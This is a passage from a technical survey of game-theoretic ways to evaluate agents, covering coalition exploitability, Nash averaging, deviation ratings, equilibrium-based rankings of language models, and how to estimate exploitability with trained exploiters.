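(A, A) is a strong Nash equilibrium because player 2 would lose 3 by joining a switch to (B, B). But the switch would raise the pair's total payoff from 0 to 7, so (A, A) has a coalition exploitability of 3.5. The minimum average-strong equilibrium lowers coalition exploitability to 7/9 by putting probability 7/9 on (B, B) and 2/9 on (A, A). However, it gives player 2 an expected payoff of −2.33. Player 2 can guarantee at least −2 by always choosing A, and so has no reason to take part without compensation.

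Compensation needs a way to make binding promises, but Geffner and colleagues cite an earlier result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showing that unrestricted promises can reduce welfare. Suppose two drivers get 1 and 2 if only the first swerves, 2 and 0 if only the second swerves, 0 each if both do, and −10 each if neither does. The first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if only the first swerves. Going straight is then always better for the first driver, so the second has to swerve, and welfare falls from 3 to 2.

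Geffner and colleagues propose a remedy in which players promise small amounts over several rounds, and any player can end the process. In the game in the table, player 1 promises player 2 one more unit for (B, B) in each of six rounds. They then play (B, B) and get 4 and 3. If either departs from the plan, both go back to (A, A). The remedy makes it more reasonable to assume that groups can share gains, but it also weakens the case for measuring stability with the original payoffs, because players who can promise payments can change which outcomes are stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if each player promised to pay the other 0.4 for cooperating, neither would gain by defecting against a cooperator.

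An alternative that needs no compensation is to use the smallest gain in a group instead of the average. This is closer to Aumann's idea. But Liu and colleagues prove that minimising this measure is NP-hard, even to a close approximation and in games with few profiles, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their method can also use the largest gain, but that counts deviations that leave every other member worse off.

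### What adding up payoffs leaves out

Neither the frontier nor coalition exploitability depends on how the players divide the total payoff. In the Battle of the Sexes, an evaluator who cares about the worse-off player would choose the coin toss over either fixed outing. But all three have the same welfare, and nobody can gain by deviating from any of them, so the frontier gives no reason to prefer the coin toss.

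Replacing total welfare with the lowest expected payoff of any player would fix this, and the frontier would still be concave and made of straight segments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new frontier would be half the old one, because the best distributions already treat the players equally. In the Battle of the Sexes, the new measure would select the coin toss.

### How hard these quantities are to compute

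If a game is given as a full payoff table, a linear program can compute the frontier and coalition exploitability in time polynomial in the table's size. Computing them becomes difficult in games with many players, where researchers describe payoffs by a compact rule because the table would be too large to write down.

For such games, finding a good coarse correlated equilibrium is hard, even though finding one of any quality can be easy. Liu and colleagues show that computing F(0) is NP-hard in eight classes of game, including congestion games and polymatrix games. Their proof uses an earlier result that it is NP-hard to tell whether these games have an outcome that gives every player their highest possible payoff. Anyone who could compute F(0) could tell by checking whether it equals the sum of those payoffs. Approximating the minimum average-strong equilibrium is also NP-hard, even when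 groups are limited to single players. In that case, a minimum below zero means that every player would lose by opting out, so the hard part is finding the equilibrium that players would lose the most by leaving.

The problems become manageable when each player's payoff depends on only a few others. The running time of Liu and colleagues' method grows with A^(t + 1), where A is the largest number of actions any player has and t is the treewidth of a graph that connects two players if they both influence someone's payoff. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and n − 1 when all n players are connected to each other. With 30 players, two actions each and a treewidth of 3, the factor is 16, compared with about a billion profiles in the full table.

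Liu and colleagues also argued that this exponential growth is unavoidable and that their method is close to the best possible. They assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables of a logical formula satisfies it. Under this hypothesis, as the formula's clauses get longer, no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

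Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that solves Boolean satisfiability in less than exponential time for clauses of any fixed length. This refutes both the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which covers clauses of three variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the ordinary one with a separate algorithm.

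The lower bound of Liu and colleagues therefore no longer has support, though nobody has disproved it, so a method whose running time grows more slowly with treewidth may or may not exist. The NP-hardness results are unaffected, because they depend only on P and NP being different.

Some older bounds on finding Nash equilibria with high welfare have also lost their support, because they assume the ordinary hypothesis. In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein showed that, if this hypothesis holds, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with close to the best welfare takes more than polynomial time. Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley and Rahul Savani strengthened the result in 2016 under the same assumption.

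A weaker assumption could restore much of what the two proofs showed. Both turn a formula with n variables into a game of size roughly 2^√n, so a polynomial-time method for such games would solve the logical problem in about 2^√n steps, far faster than the new algorithms. Finding the exact Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare is also still NP-hard. An earlier bound for approximate equilibria, by Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer, assumes that it is hard to find a small group of fully connected points hidden in a random network, which the refutation does not contradict.

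None of this makes the frontier faster to compute in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

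## Ratings relative to a pool of other agents

Computing a welfare frontier requires every player's payoff for every combination of actions. Researchers usually have only a set of trained agents and the results of playing them against each other. They can treat those results as a meta-game in which each agent is a strategy. An equilibrium of the meta-game is then a natural set of opponents for rating each agent.

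### Nash averaging

The simplest rating is an agent's average result against the pool, but this depends on how many similar agents the pool contains. Suppose the pool consists of three agents that always play Rock, Paper and Scissors respectively. Each averages 0. Adding a second Rock agent raises Paper's average to 0.25 and lowers Scissors' to −0.25, although neither agent has changed.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results, have the same weakness. Elo ratings also imply that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The paper's Go data contradict this. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three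 pairings.

Their alternative is Nash averaging. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the pool, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let p* be the equilibrium of this game with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads its probability most evenly. An agent's rating is its expected payoff against p*:

Rating(a) = Σ over b of p*(b) u(a, b)

In the pool with two Rocks, p* gives each Rock probability 1/6 and gives Paper and Scissors 1/3 each. All four agents are rated 0, the same rating the original three had before the copy was added.

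The method also works when agents are scored on tasks. One player chooses an agent to raise the score, and the other chooses a task to lower it. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs of the time, because the equilibrium put most of its weight on tasks that were hard for the programs.

Balduzzi and colleagues present invariance to copies as a general property of Nash averaging, but it can fail if the pool has several equilibria. Suppose A and B draw with each other, A beats C by 1, and B beats C by 3. Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. Nash averaging selects the most even one, which uses A and B half the time each, so C is rated −2. If a copy of B is added, the most even equilibrium uses A and the two Bs a third of the time each, and C's rating falls to −2.33. The ratings of A and B stay at 0.

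### Which equilibrium to use in a general-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, the choice of equilibrium can affect the ratings only of agents that do worse than the value of the game, but in a general-sum game it can affect every rating. In the Stag Hunt, for example, Stag rates above Hare (4 to 3) if the opponent comes from the (Stag, Stag) equilibrium, below it (0 to 3) if the opponent comes from (Hare, Hare), and level with it (3 each) if the opponent comes from the mixed equilibrium.

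In *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022), Marris, Lanctot and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using coarse correlated equilibria. These form a convex set, so exactly one has the highest entropy, and it is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. A strategy's rating is its expected payoff when the shared signal recommends it. A strategy that is never recommended would have no rating, so they suggest relaxing the equilibrium slightly to give every strategy some probability.

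### Li and Wellman's procedure

Li and Wellman kept Nash equilibrium and extended the meta-game from individual agents to the algorithms that train them. An algorithm can produce very different agents from different random seeds, as the Hanabi experiments showed, so they treated each algorithm as a random choice among its training runs:

1. Train each algorithm several times with different seeds.
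2. For each algorithm, draw the same number of runs at random, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The algorithm's strategy is an equal mixture of the runs drawn.
3. Calculate the average payoff of every algorithm against every other one and against itself, assigning the roles in the game at random. This table is the empirical meta-game.
4. Find a symmetric equilibrium of the meta-game with the highest entropy, and calculate each algorithm's scores.
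5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times to see how much the scores depend on which runs were drawn.

In step 4, the solver uses a yes-or-no variable for each algorithm to record whether the equilibrium leaves it out. Algorithms in the equilibrium must all earn the same payoff, and the others must earn no more than that. The solver then looks for the most even distribution that meets these conditions, which may not be unique.

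Let u(a, b) be the payoff to a player using a against b, and let σ* be the equilibrium. Li and Wellman report three scores for each algorithm m:

Regret(m) = [ max over m′ of u(m′, σ*) ] − u(m, σ*)

Uniform score(m) = average over m′ of u(m, m′)

Nash bargaining score(m) = u(m, σ*) × u(σ*, m)

Regret is the most that a player who uses algorithm m against opponents drawn from the equilibrium σ* could gain by switching to another algorithm in the pool. It is zero for every algorithm that has positive probability in σ*. The uniform score is an average return like the one in AggregateScore. The bargaining score multiplies the algorithm's payoff by its opponent's, so it is high only if both do well.

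One advantage of a product over a sum is that, if the algorithm always plays the same role, doubling the scale of the opponent's payoffs doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, the product depends on which payoff counts as zero. In a negotiation, the natural choice is the payoff when there is no deal.

### Seventeen methods in a negotiation game

Li and Wellman tested 17 methods on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, and all the goods together are worth 10 to each player. The first version allowed up to ten rounds, with no penalty for taking longer. The second allowed 30, but each round had a 12.5% chance of ending the game without a deal, and each round of delay reduced payoffs by 6.5%.

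They trained each learning method with ten seeds, simulated 20,000 negotiations for every pair of policies, and resampled the meta-game a million times. The methods fall into four groups:

- Self-play methods include R-NaD, along with IDPPO and MAPPO, two versions of a standard policy-gradient algorithm.
- Population methods include FCP, which trains an agent against partners of varied skill.
- Search methods, such as G-Search and VA-Search, simulate possible continuations before each move. G-Search-PN uses the network trained by G-Search but does not search during play. G-Search-R-NaD and G-Search-IDPPO add search to networks trained by other methods.
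- Three fixed rules provide a baseline. Tough never accepts an offer, Soft always accepts, and Uniform acts at random.

The table gives the scores for 11 of the 17:

| Method | First game: regret | Uniform score | Bargaining score | Second game: regret | Uniform score | Bargaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 0.002 | 6.16 | 44.01 | 0.000 | 6.15 | 43.68 |
| G-Search | 0.010 | 6.22 | 44.35 | 0.005 | 6.08 | 43.20 |
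| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.98 | 42.01 | 0.045 | 6.12 | 44.07 |
| VA-Search | 0.092 | 6.07 | 40.84 | 0.075 | 6.06 | 42.61 |
| G-Search-IDPPO | 0.480 | 6.09 | 36.39 | 0.450 | 5.82 | 37.00 |
| G-Search-PN | 0.575 | 5.81 | 42.17 | 0.294 | 5.83 | 42.29 |
| MAPPO | 0.721 | 5.60 | 32.83 | 1.135 | 5.31 | 31.88 |
| FCP | 1.116 | 5.80 | 38.67 | 0.360 | 5.86 | 43.32 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.02 | 6.58 | 4.542 | 2.69 | 2.27 |
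| Soft | 3.189 | 3.77 | 27.02 | 1.918 | 4.35 | 35.99 |
| Uniform | 4.274 | 2.39 | 11.98 | 4.161 | 2.37 | 12.56 |

The same four methods have the lowest regret in both games, in the same order. Three of them search during play, and adding search always reduced regret.

The measures give different rankings below the top four. In the first game, G-Search-PN is ninth by regret but third by bargaining score, although its lead over R-NaD is within the margin of error. G-Search-IDPPO is third by uniform score, eighth by regret and twelfth by bargaining score. In the second game, FCP is sixth by regret and third by bargaining score.

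One can estimate what lies behind these differences. Averaged over the methods in the equilibrium, the bargaining score equals the square of the equilibrium payoff. In the first game, G-Search-R-NaD and G-Search both have almost no regret and score about 44, so the equilibrium payoff is about 6.6. Subtracting a method's regret gives its own payoff, and dividing its bargaining score by that payoff gives its opponent's:

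| Method, first game | Own payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| G-Search-IDPPO | about 6.2 | about 5.9 |
| G-Search-PN | about 6.1 | about 6.9 |
| Tough | about 4.8 | about 1.4 |

G-Search-IDPPO ranks above G-Search-PN by regret because its own payoff is about 0.1 higher, even though its opponent's is about 1 lower. An evaluator might accept that trade when choosing a negotiator for one party, but should not when choosing a method for both. Tough lowers its own payoff as well as its opponent's, because many of its negotiations end without a deal.

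The uniform score also differs from regret because it gives equal weight to all the methods, including the three fixed rules, so a method can raise its score by doing well against opponents that nobody would choose. Li and Wellman regard regret as the better guide to robustness, but add that an evaluator with reason to expect flawed opponents should measure regret against those.

Measuring only the Nash gap would have missed large differences between the methods in this study. Li and Wellman estimated each method's total deviation gain in the full game and found that most methods reliably reached approximate equilibria. Yet the methods' regret in the meta-game varied widely because, as in Hanabi, agents that are stable with their own partners can do badly with others.

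### How copies change maximum-entropy ratings

The choice of the most even equilibrium has a serious weakness in general-sum games, because copying a strategy can change which equilibrium is the most even. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, demonstrate this with a version of Chicken in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Swerve | Straight |
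|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −12, −12 |

In the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12 and has an expected payoff of −1/12 from either action. The total entropy across both drivers is 0.83 bits in the mixed equilibrium and zero in the pure ones.

Now give both drivers a second, identical way to go straight. In what was a pure equilibrium, the driver who goes straight can toss a coin between the two copies, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. The mixed equilibrium can reach only 0.994 bits. It is no longer the most even, and the ratings change completely:

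| Rating | Before copying, either driver | After copying, driver who goes straight | After copying, driver who swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −1/12 | 0 | −1 |
| Straight | −1/12 | 1 | −12 |

Li and Wellman's method would avoid this change, because it considers only symmetric equilibria and the mixed equilibrium is the only symmetric one here. But adding copies of an action can also change which symmetric equilibrium is the most even. In the Stag Hunt with one copy of each action, the most even equilibrium is the mixed one, and both actions have a regret of zero. With three copies of Hare, it is the one where everyone hunts hare, and Stag's regret rises to 3. With ten copies of Stag and one of Hare, it is the one where everyone hunts stag, and Hare's regret is 1.

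Real pools often contain near-copies. For instance, seven of the 17 methods in the negotiation study are variants of two search algorithms. The study does not show whether removing some of them would have changed the ranking.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues fix the selection rule with affinity entropy, which measures how similar two strategies are by comparing their payoffs against every combination of the other players' strategies. It treats exact copies as a single strategy. They start from a distribution that gives each group of copies equal total weight, then follow a path of approximate equilibria, in which players make fewer and fewer mistakes, to a Nash equilibrium.

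They tested the repair on 500 prompts and the responses of 17 language models from 2024. In their meta-game, two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a prompt and earns more when that prompt separates the two models. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply after 250 were added, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the responses, so its first place is weak evidence of its quality, but this does not affect the comparison of how redundant prompts changed the two rankings.

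The ratings still depend on the choice of equilibrium, since Liu, Gemp and colleagues found 128 mixed equilibria of this meta-game, each with different ratings. The one their method selected did best when players could not be sure which equilibrium the others were following.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues avoid choosing an equilibrium altogether. *Deviation Ratings* instead finds a unique set of deviation gains, which several equilibria may share. For a joint distribution σ, the gain of player i from committing in advance to strategy a is

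δᵢ(a) = Σ over π of σ(π) [ uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

The CCE gap uses only the largest of these gains for each player and counts negative ones as zero. Deviation ratings keep a separate gain for every strategy, including the negative ones. A sequence of linear programs finds them:

1. Choose σ to make the largest gain of any player's strategy as small as possible. In the linear program, this means minimising a number t, subject to every gain being at most t.
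2. Identify the strategies whose gains cannot go below t without raising another gain above it. Give them the rating t and fix their gains at that value.
3. Minimise the largest gain among the remaining strategies, while keeping the fixed gains as they are.
4. Repeat until every strategy has a rating.

Each program fixes at least one rating, so the procedure needs at most as many programs as there are strategies. No rating is above zero, because a coarse correlated equilibrium always exists and gives nobody a positive gain. A rating of −2 means a player would lose 2 by using that strategy instead of following the signal.

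A Stag Hunt with a third action, staying home, illustrates the steps. A player who stays home gets 1 whatever the other does. Against a player who stays home, a stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter gets 3.

The first program finds the same distribution as in the original Stag Hunt, with probability 3/4 on (Stag, Stag) and 1/4 on (Hare, Hare). Committing to either action loses 0.75, so Stag and Hare are both rated −0.75.

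The second program has only one action left to rate. The fixed gains leave just one possible distribution, under which each player expects 3.75. Staying home pays 1, so its rating is 1 − 3.75 = −2.75. The table compares these ratings with average payoffs in two pools, one of which contains extra copies of Stag:

| Action | Deviation rating, either pool | Average payoff, one copy of each action | Average payoff, seven copies of Stag |
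|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | −0.75 | 1.33 | 3.11 |
| Hare | −0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay home | −2.75 | 1 | 1 |

Copying Stag moves it above Hare in the average but leaves the deviation ratings unchanged.

Marris, Liu and colleagues prove that deviation ratings exist and are unique for any number of players and any payoffs. The ratings are unique because each program has a single optimal value for t, even if many distributions achieve it.

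The proof of copy invariance is also short. Committing to a copy gives the same gain as committing to the original, so the copy's constraint is redundant. The copy also creates new profiles, but their payoffs duplicate those of existing profiles. Moving probability between duplicates changes no gain, so the range of possible gains stays the same.

By a similar argument, a new strategy that mixes existing ones has a rating equal to the average of their ratings, weighted by the probability of playing each. A strategy that always does at least as well as another never gets a lower rating.

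Deviation ratings also avoid the problem with Nash averaging in the earlier example, where A and B draw and both beat C. A and B are rated 0. The second program then minimizes C's gain by having the opponent always use B, which gives C a rating of −3. Extra copies of B do not change this.

Deviation ratings do not solve the problem of finding equilibria with high payoffs, as the tie between Stag and Hare shows. The ratings measure how much a player loses by ignoring the signal, and they can be equal even when one action leads to a much better outcome. If the payoff for a joint stag hunt were 400 instead of 4, Stag and Hare would still tie, at about −2.98. Under the distribution behind those ratings, the players would hunt stag together only 0.75% of the time, because doing so more often would reduce the loss from ignoring the signal and always hunting stag.

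### Rating language models

Marris, Liu and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks for language models. They built a three-player game in which two players each choose a model and earn its score on the task minus the other model's score. The third player chooses the task and earns the absolute difference between the two scores, which favors tasks that separate the models. The researchers chose this design because a task player rewarded only for low scores would pick tasks that every model fails.

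GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. Each had particular strengths, such as code generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Average scores and Elo ratings, which gave almost the same order, separated these models. The data are from August 2024, so the results are now more useful for comparing rating methods than for comparing models.

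The tie may be the right answer for someone who doesn't know which tasks will matter, but it is less useful to a company that needs a model mainly for summarising. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises this objection to all methods that ignore copies of tasks. These methods leave no way to give an important task more weight, and they may judge agents on only a few tasks even when data on many are available.

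The objection applies to copies of agents too. If nine in ten of an agent's future partners will hunt stag, a pool with nine stag hunters for every hare hunter contains useful information that deviation ratings discard. Ignoring copies makes sense when their number is accidental or can be manipulated, as on a public leaderboard where anyone can submit prompts. When the pool is a fair sample of the opponents or tasks an agent will face, a plain average better estimates how well the agent will do.

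Another response is to produce separate ratings for each kind of task or user. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called NashEval. For each context, such as a prompt, two imaginary players choose among the agents. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer its agent's answer minus the share who prefer the other agent's. This game is zero-sum, so it avoids the worst problems of equilibrium selection, and a small added term makes the equilibrium unique. The agents that the players choose at equilibrium are the winners for that context.

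People usually compare only a few agents on each prompt, so NashEval estimates the missing comparisons and corrects for errors in the estimates. It then trains a model to predict the equilibrium from the context, which avoids solving a new game for every prompt.

Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, using preferences from three external judges. Its choices had an average exploitability of 0.380, compared with 0.395 for a score-based method that took account of the prompt and 0.423 for a method that used the same mixture of models for every prompt. The improvement is modest, since at an exploitability of 0.38 a rival who knew the true preferences could still win by about 69% to 31% if there were no ties.

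The paper states that direct comparisons favoured NashEval over every competitor, but its results list one exception, a simpler score-based model that beat NashEval by 0.014. NashEval did better with five driving agents, where its exploitability was 0.066, compared with 0.105 for the single mixture.

### Opponents who are not in the pool

None of these ratings accounts for opponents outside the pool. In a pool of Rock and Paper, Paper ranks first, but adding Scissors makes all three equal. Invariance to copies and mixtures does not prevent this, because Scissors is neither a copy nor a mixture of Rock and Paper. Similarly, the Go program KataGo would have rated highly in a pool of ordinary Go programs, because the programs that exploited its weakness did not exist until researchers trained them.

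Defenders of pool ratings can reply that copy invariance makes it safe to enlarge the pool. With a plain average, adding a hundred similar attackers would distort every score, so someone must decide how many to include. With deviation ratings, exact copies have no effect, so evaluators can include every opponent they find, along with new ones trained to exploit the leading agents. A better search for opponents then makes the ratings more reliable. However, the ratings still depend on someone finding the opponents that can exploit an agent.

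Evaluators can also reserve some opponents for testing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes an early benchmark of this kind. Agents could train in each game environment but never with the background players used in the tests. The score was the tested agents' average return when they played with these unfamiliar players, in more than 80 scenarios.

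In some Melting Pot scenarios, the tested agents were the majority and had to cope with a few newcomers, while in others they were visitors who had to fit in with an established group. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own, which training scores would not have shown. The benchmark tests more than a fixed pool of familiar agents does, but its score is still an average over the background players that Leibo and colleagues happened to train.

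A stronger check is to measure deviation gains in the full game, where a player may switch to any strategy. Marris, Liu and colleagues did this in two games small enough for exact calculation. They started with eight random policies for each player, rated them, replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random policies, and repeated. They then measured the CCE gap of an equilibrium among the surviving policies against every possible deviation.

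Selecting policies by deviation rating reduced the Nash gap in both three-player Kuhn poker and the bargaining game Sheriff, while selecting by average payoff reduced it only in Kuhn poker. Ratings from a small pool can therefore provide some information about opponents outside it. But average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both rules, so the selected policies were more stable but did not earn higher payoffs.

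## Measuring the gap when best responses must be learned

All the measures of stability in the earlier sections require finding a best response. In a payoff table, this means comparing a few entries. In a large game, researchers usually have to train a program, called an exploiter, to play against the fixed strategy, and they report how much it gains. That figure can be lower or higher than the true deviation gain.

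### Two opposite errors

No exploiter can gain more on average than a best response, and a badly trained one gains less. A small estimated gap may therefore mean that the strategy is hard to exploit or that the exploiter is weak. Large gaps are easier to interpret because an exploiter that gains a lot shows that a profitable deviation exists. In one test in *Reinforcement Learning*, exploiters won more than half their games against agents from every training method, and over 90% against some of them. Better exploiters could only have increased the estimated gaps, so none of the agents was close to equilibrium.

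Chance can instead make the estimate too high. Researchers measure gains over a finite number of games, so reporting the best result from several exploiters favours the luckiest one. Suppose three exploiters face the even mix in Rock, Paper, Scissors, with one always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. Each gains zero on average. Over 100 rounds, however, each result has a standard error of about 0.08 per round, and the highest of the three results is about 0.07 on average. The same effect helps explain why Lanctot and colleagues measured an exploitability of 9.31 for uniform random play instead of zero.

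Picking the best exploiter on one set of games and measuring its gain on a new set prevents luck in the first set from inflating the result. The measured gain is then correct on average for that exploiter. Because the exploiter may be weaker than a best response, the estimate of the gap may still be too low on average, but not too high.

### How exact computation works

Once the opponents' strategies are fixed, a program can find a best response by working backwards from the end of the game. Hidden information makes this harder because a player must act the same way in all the situations it cannot tell apart. These situations together form one information state.

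Suppose the first player in two-player Kuhn poker always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack half the time. If the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, the first player is twice as likely to hold the King as the Jack. Calling loses 2 chips to the King and wins 2 from the Jack, for an average of −2 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = −0.67. Folding loses 1, so calling is the best response. If the first player bluffed only a third of the time, the King would be three times as likely as the Jack, and calling and folding would each lose 1 chip on average.

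The program has to make this comparison at every information state, which is impossible in the largest games. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, count at least 1.3 × 10²⁰ information states in a simplified form of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, extended exact computation to five games with 6 to 27 million information states each, compared with 936 in two-player Leduc poker, the usual test. One of the five is a version of Liar's Dice, and the others are forms of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

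Their program describes a strategy by how likely the player is to choose each sequence of its own actions, given what it observes. This description is roughly 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. It also makes each player's expected payoff linear in these probabilities for that player, so one backward pass finds the best response. The calculation takes less than two minutes per strategy profile. In a smaller version of Liar's Dice, it took 0.45 seconds, compared with 527 seconds for the standard routine in OpenSpiel.

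### What 7,000 training runs showed

Rudolph and colleagues used these tools to test the widespread belief that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information. Many researchers had built specialised algorithms instead, but Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the ordinary methods had simply never been tuned well.

One study compared three ordinary methods, PPO, PPG and MMD, with four specialised ones, NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD. NFSP builds on fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. PSRO builds on double oracle, and ESCHER on counterfactual regret minimization.

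For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds, a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best settings with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. The best of 50 settings ranks first partly by luck, so new seeds are needed to measure it fairly, just as new games are needed to evaluate an exploiter. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the ordinary methods on exact exploitability. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases, but ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did badly in most games. In one form of Hex, however, several of its settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others, so a single lucky run could have made PSRO look perfect there.

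Direct matches gave similar results. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the three ordinary methods were never more than 0.03 per game apart. They beat NFSP by 0.08 to 0.30 and PSRO by 0.27 to 0.49.

This is strong evidence that ordinary policy-gradient methods should be included in any comparison, but weaker evidence against the ideas behind the specialised methods. Rudolph and colleagues point out that four of their five games are alike, that they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and that longer training might change the results. They also tuned algorithms they expected to lose, and published every run so that others could check the tuning.

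Later work suggests that R-NaD's problem lay in how it updated the policy, which can be replaced. When Yu and colleagues used PPO for the update and kept the overall structure, the algorithm improved substantially in larger games but sometimes got worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker. A researcher who tested only on those two games could have rejected a change that helps in larger ones, which supports Rudolph and colleagues' case for larger benchmarks.

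Exact values also reveal small improvements. Fan and Farina reported a new method whose exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of four tuned policy-gradient methods. That difference would be hard to trust if each figure came from an exploiter that might have missed a fifth of the available gain.

### Training a fresh exploiter

When a game is too large to compute best responses exactly, researchers usually freeze the learned policy and train a new agent to exploit it. Yu and colleagues did this for Battleship, no-limit hold'em and Liar's Dice with five dice per player. They trained each exploiter with PPO for 10,000 updates, using the same network design as the policies, which had trained for 250,000 updates. Every method they compared faced exploiters with the same training budget, and the results are averages over five seeds.

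Equal budgets are fairer than unequal ones, but they do not guarantee equal errors. If one policy's weakness takes 5,000 updates to find and another's takes 50,000, the second policy will look safer even if its weakness is worse. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are lower bounds. As a check, they had the policies play each other and found broadly the same ranking. But a policy can beat all its rivals and still have a large gap, as KataGo did.

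A better check is to run the exploiter on games where the exact answer is available. *Approximate exploitability* did this with an exploiter that combines learning with search. The exploiter's estimates converged to the exact values in small games, and in larger ones it learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, a self-play method. An exploiter that succeeds in small games may still miss weaknesses in large ones, but failure in small games would be a clear warning.

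Training several exploiters with different algorithms is another safeguard. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trained three per policy and reported the highest result. The gains had levelled off, changing by less than 1% over the last 50 of 200 training iterations. The two weaker exploiters reached at least 97% of the strongest one's gain in two test problems and 94% in a third. Agreement this close makes a badly trained exploiter unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against the existence of a better strategy that all three algorithms would miss.

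The same doubt affects curves that show a gap shrinking during training. In *Beyond Reasoning*, exploiters for three-player Liar's Poker gained about 1 unit per round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later versions. The agent probably improved, but its remaining mistakes may also have become harder to find, in which case the true gap fell by less than the measured gap did.

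### Using a fixed pool of exploiters

Training a new exploiter for every strategy takes a lot of computation, so some researchers use a fixed pool of opponents instead. Lanctot and colleagues measured how much exploitability a fixed pool misses. They tested each of their 43 bots against the pool and against eight trained exploiters, which used two learning algorithms with four memory lengths each. On average, the best opponent in the pool won 316.1 points per match against a bot, and the best trained exploiter won 420.3.

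For most bots, the pool found between 50% and 100% of the gain. This variation can change the rankings, whereas a constant share of three quarters would not. For example, a bot that can lose 150 points could score 75 and rank as safer than a bot that can lose 100 and scores 100.

The trained exploiters' estimates of exploitability were not exact either. Their lowest estimate for any bot was 4.8, so their estimate for Randbot, which plays at random, must have been too high.

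*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) gives an exact formula for what a pool misses in a two-player zero-sum game:

Full gap = gap within the pool + Σ over i of [ best payoff from any strategy − best payoff from the pool ]

Both payoffs in the brackets are player i's payoffs against the opponent's reported strategy. Suppose the pool for Rock, Paper, Scissors contains only Rock and Paper, and both players use the same mixture:

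| Mixture | Gap within the pool | Missed by the pool | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Paper | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half Rock, half Paper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One third Rock, two thirds Paper | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Always playing Paper ranks first against the pool, although it has the largest gap in the full game. Its best response, Scissors, is not in the pool.

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022) found such a reversal in an experiment reported in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. They pooled the strategies produced by several training methods and measured each method's gap within the pool. Fictitious play had a larger gap than another method in the full game but a smaller one in the pool. Adding strategies to a pool can only raise the measured gaps towards their true values, but it may raise some much faster than others.

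### Learning a best-response function

Some algorithms try to minimise the gap directly, so they need new best responses at every step of training. A single exploiter has trouble learning them fast enough, because a small change in a strategy can reverse the best response to it. For example, suppose player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and player 2 pays player 1 the product xy. Player 2's best response is the lowest possible y when x is positive and the highest possible y when x is negative. If both players improve by small steps, they circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) without reaching it.

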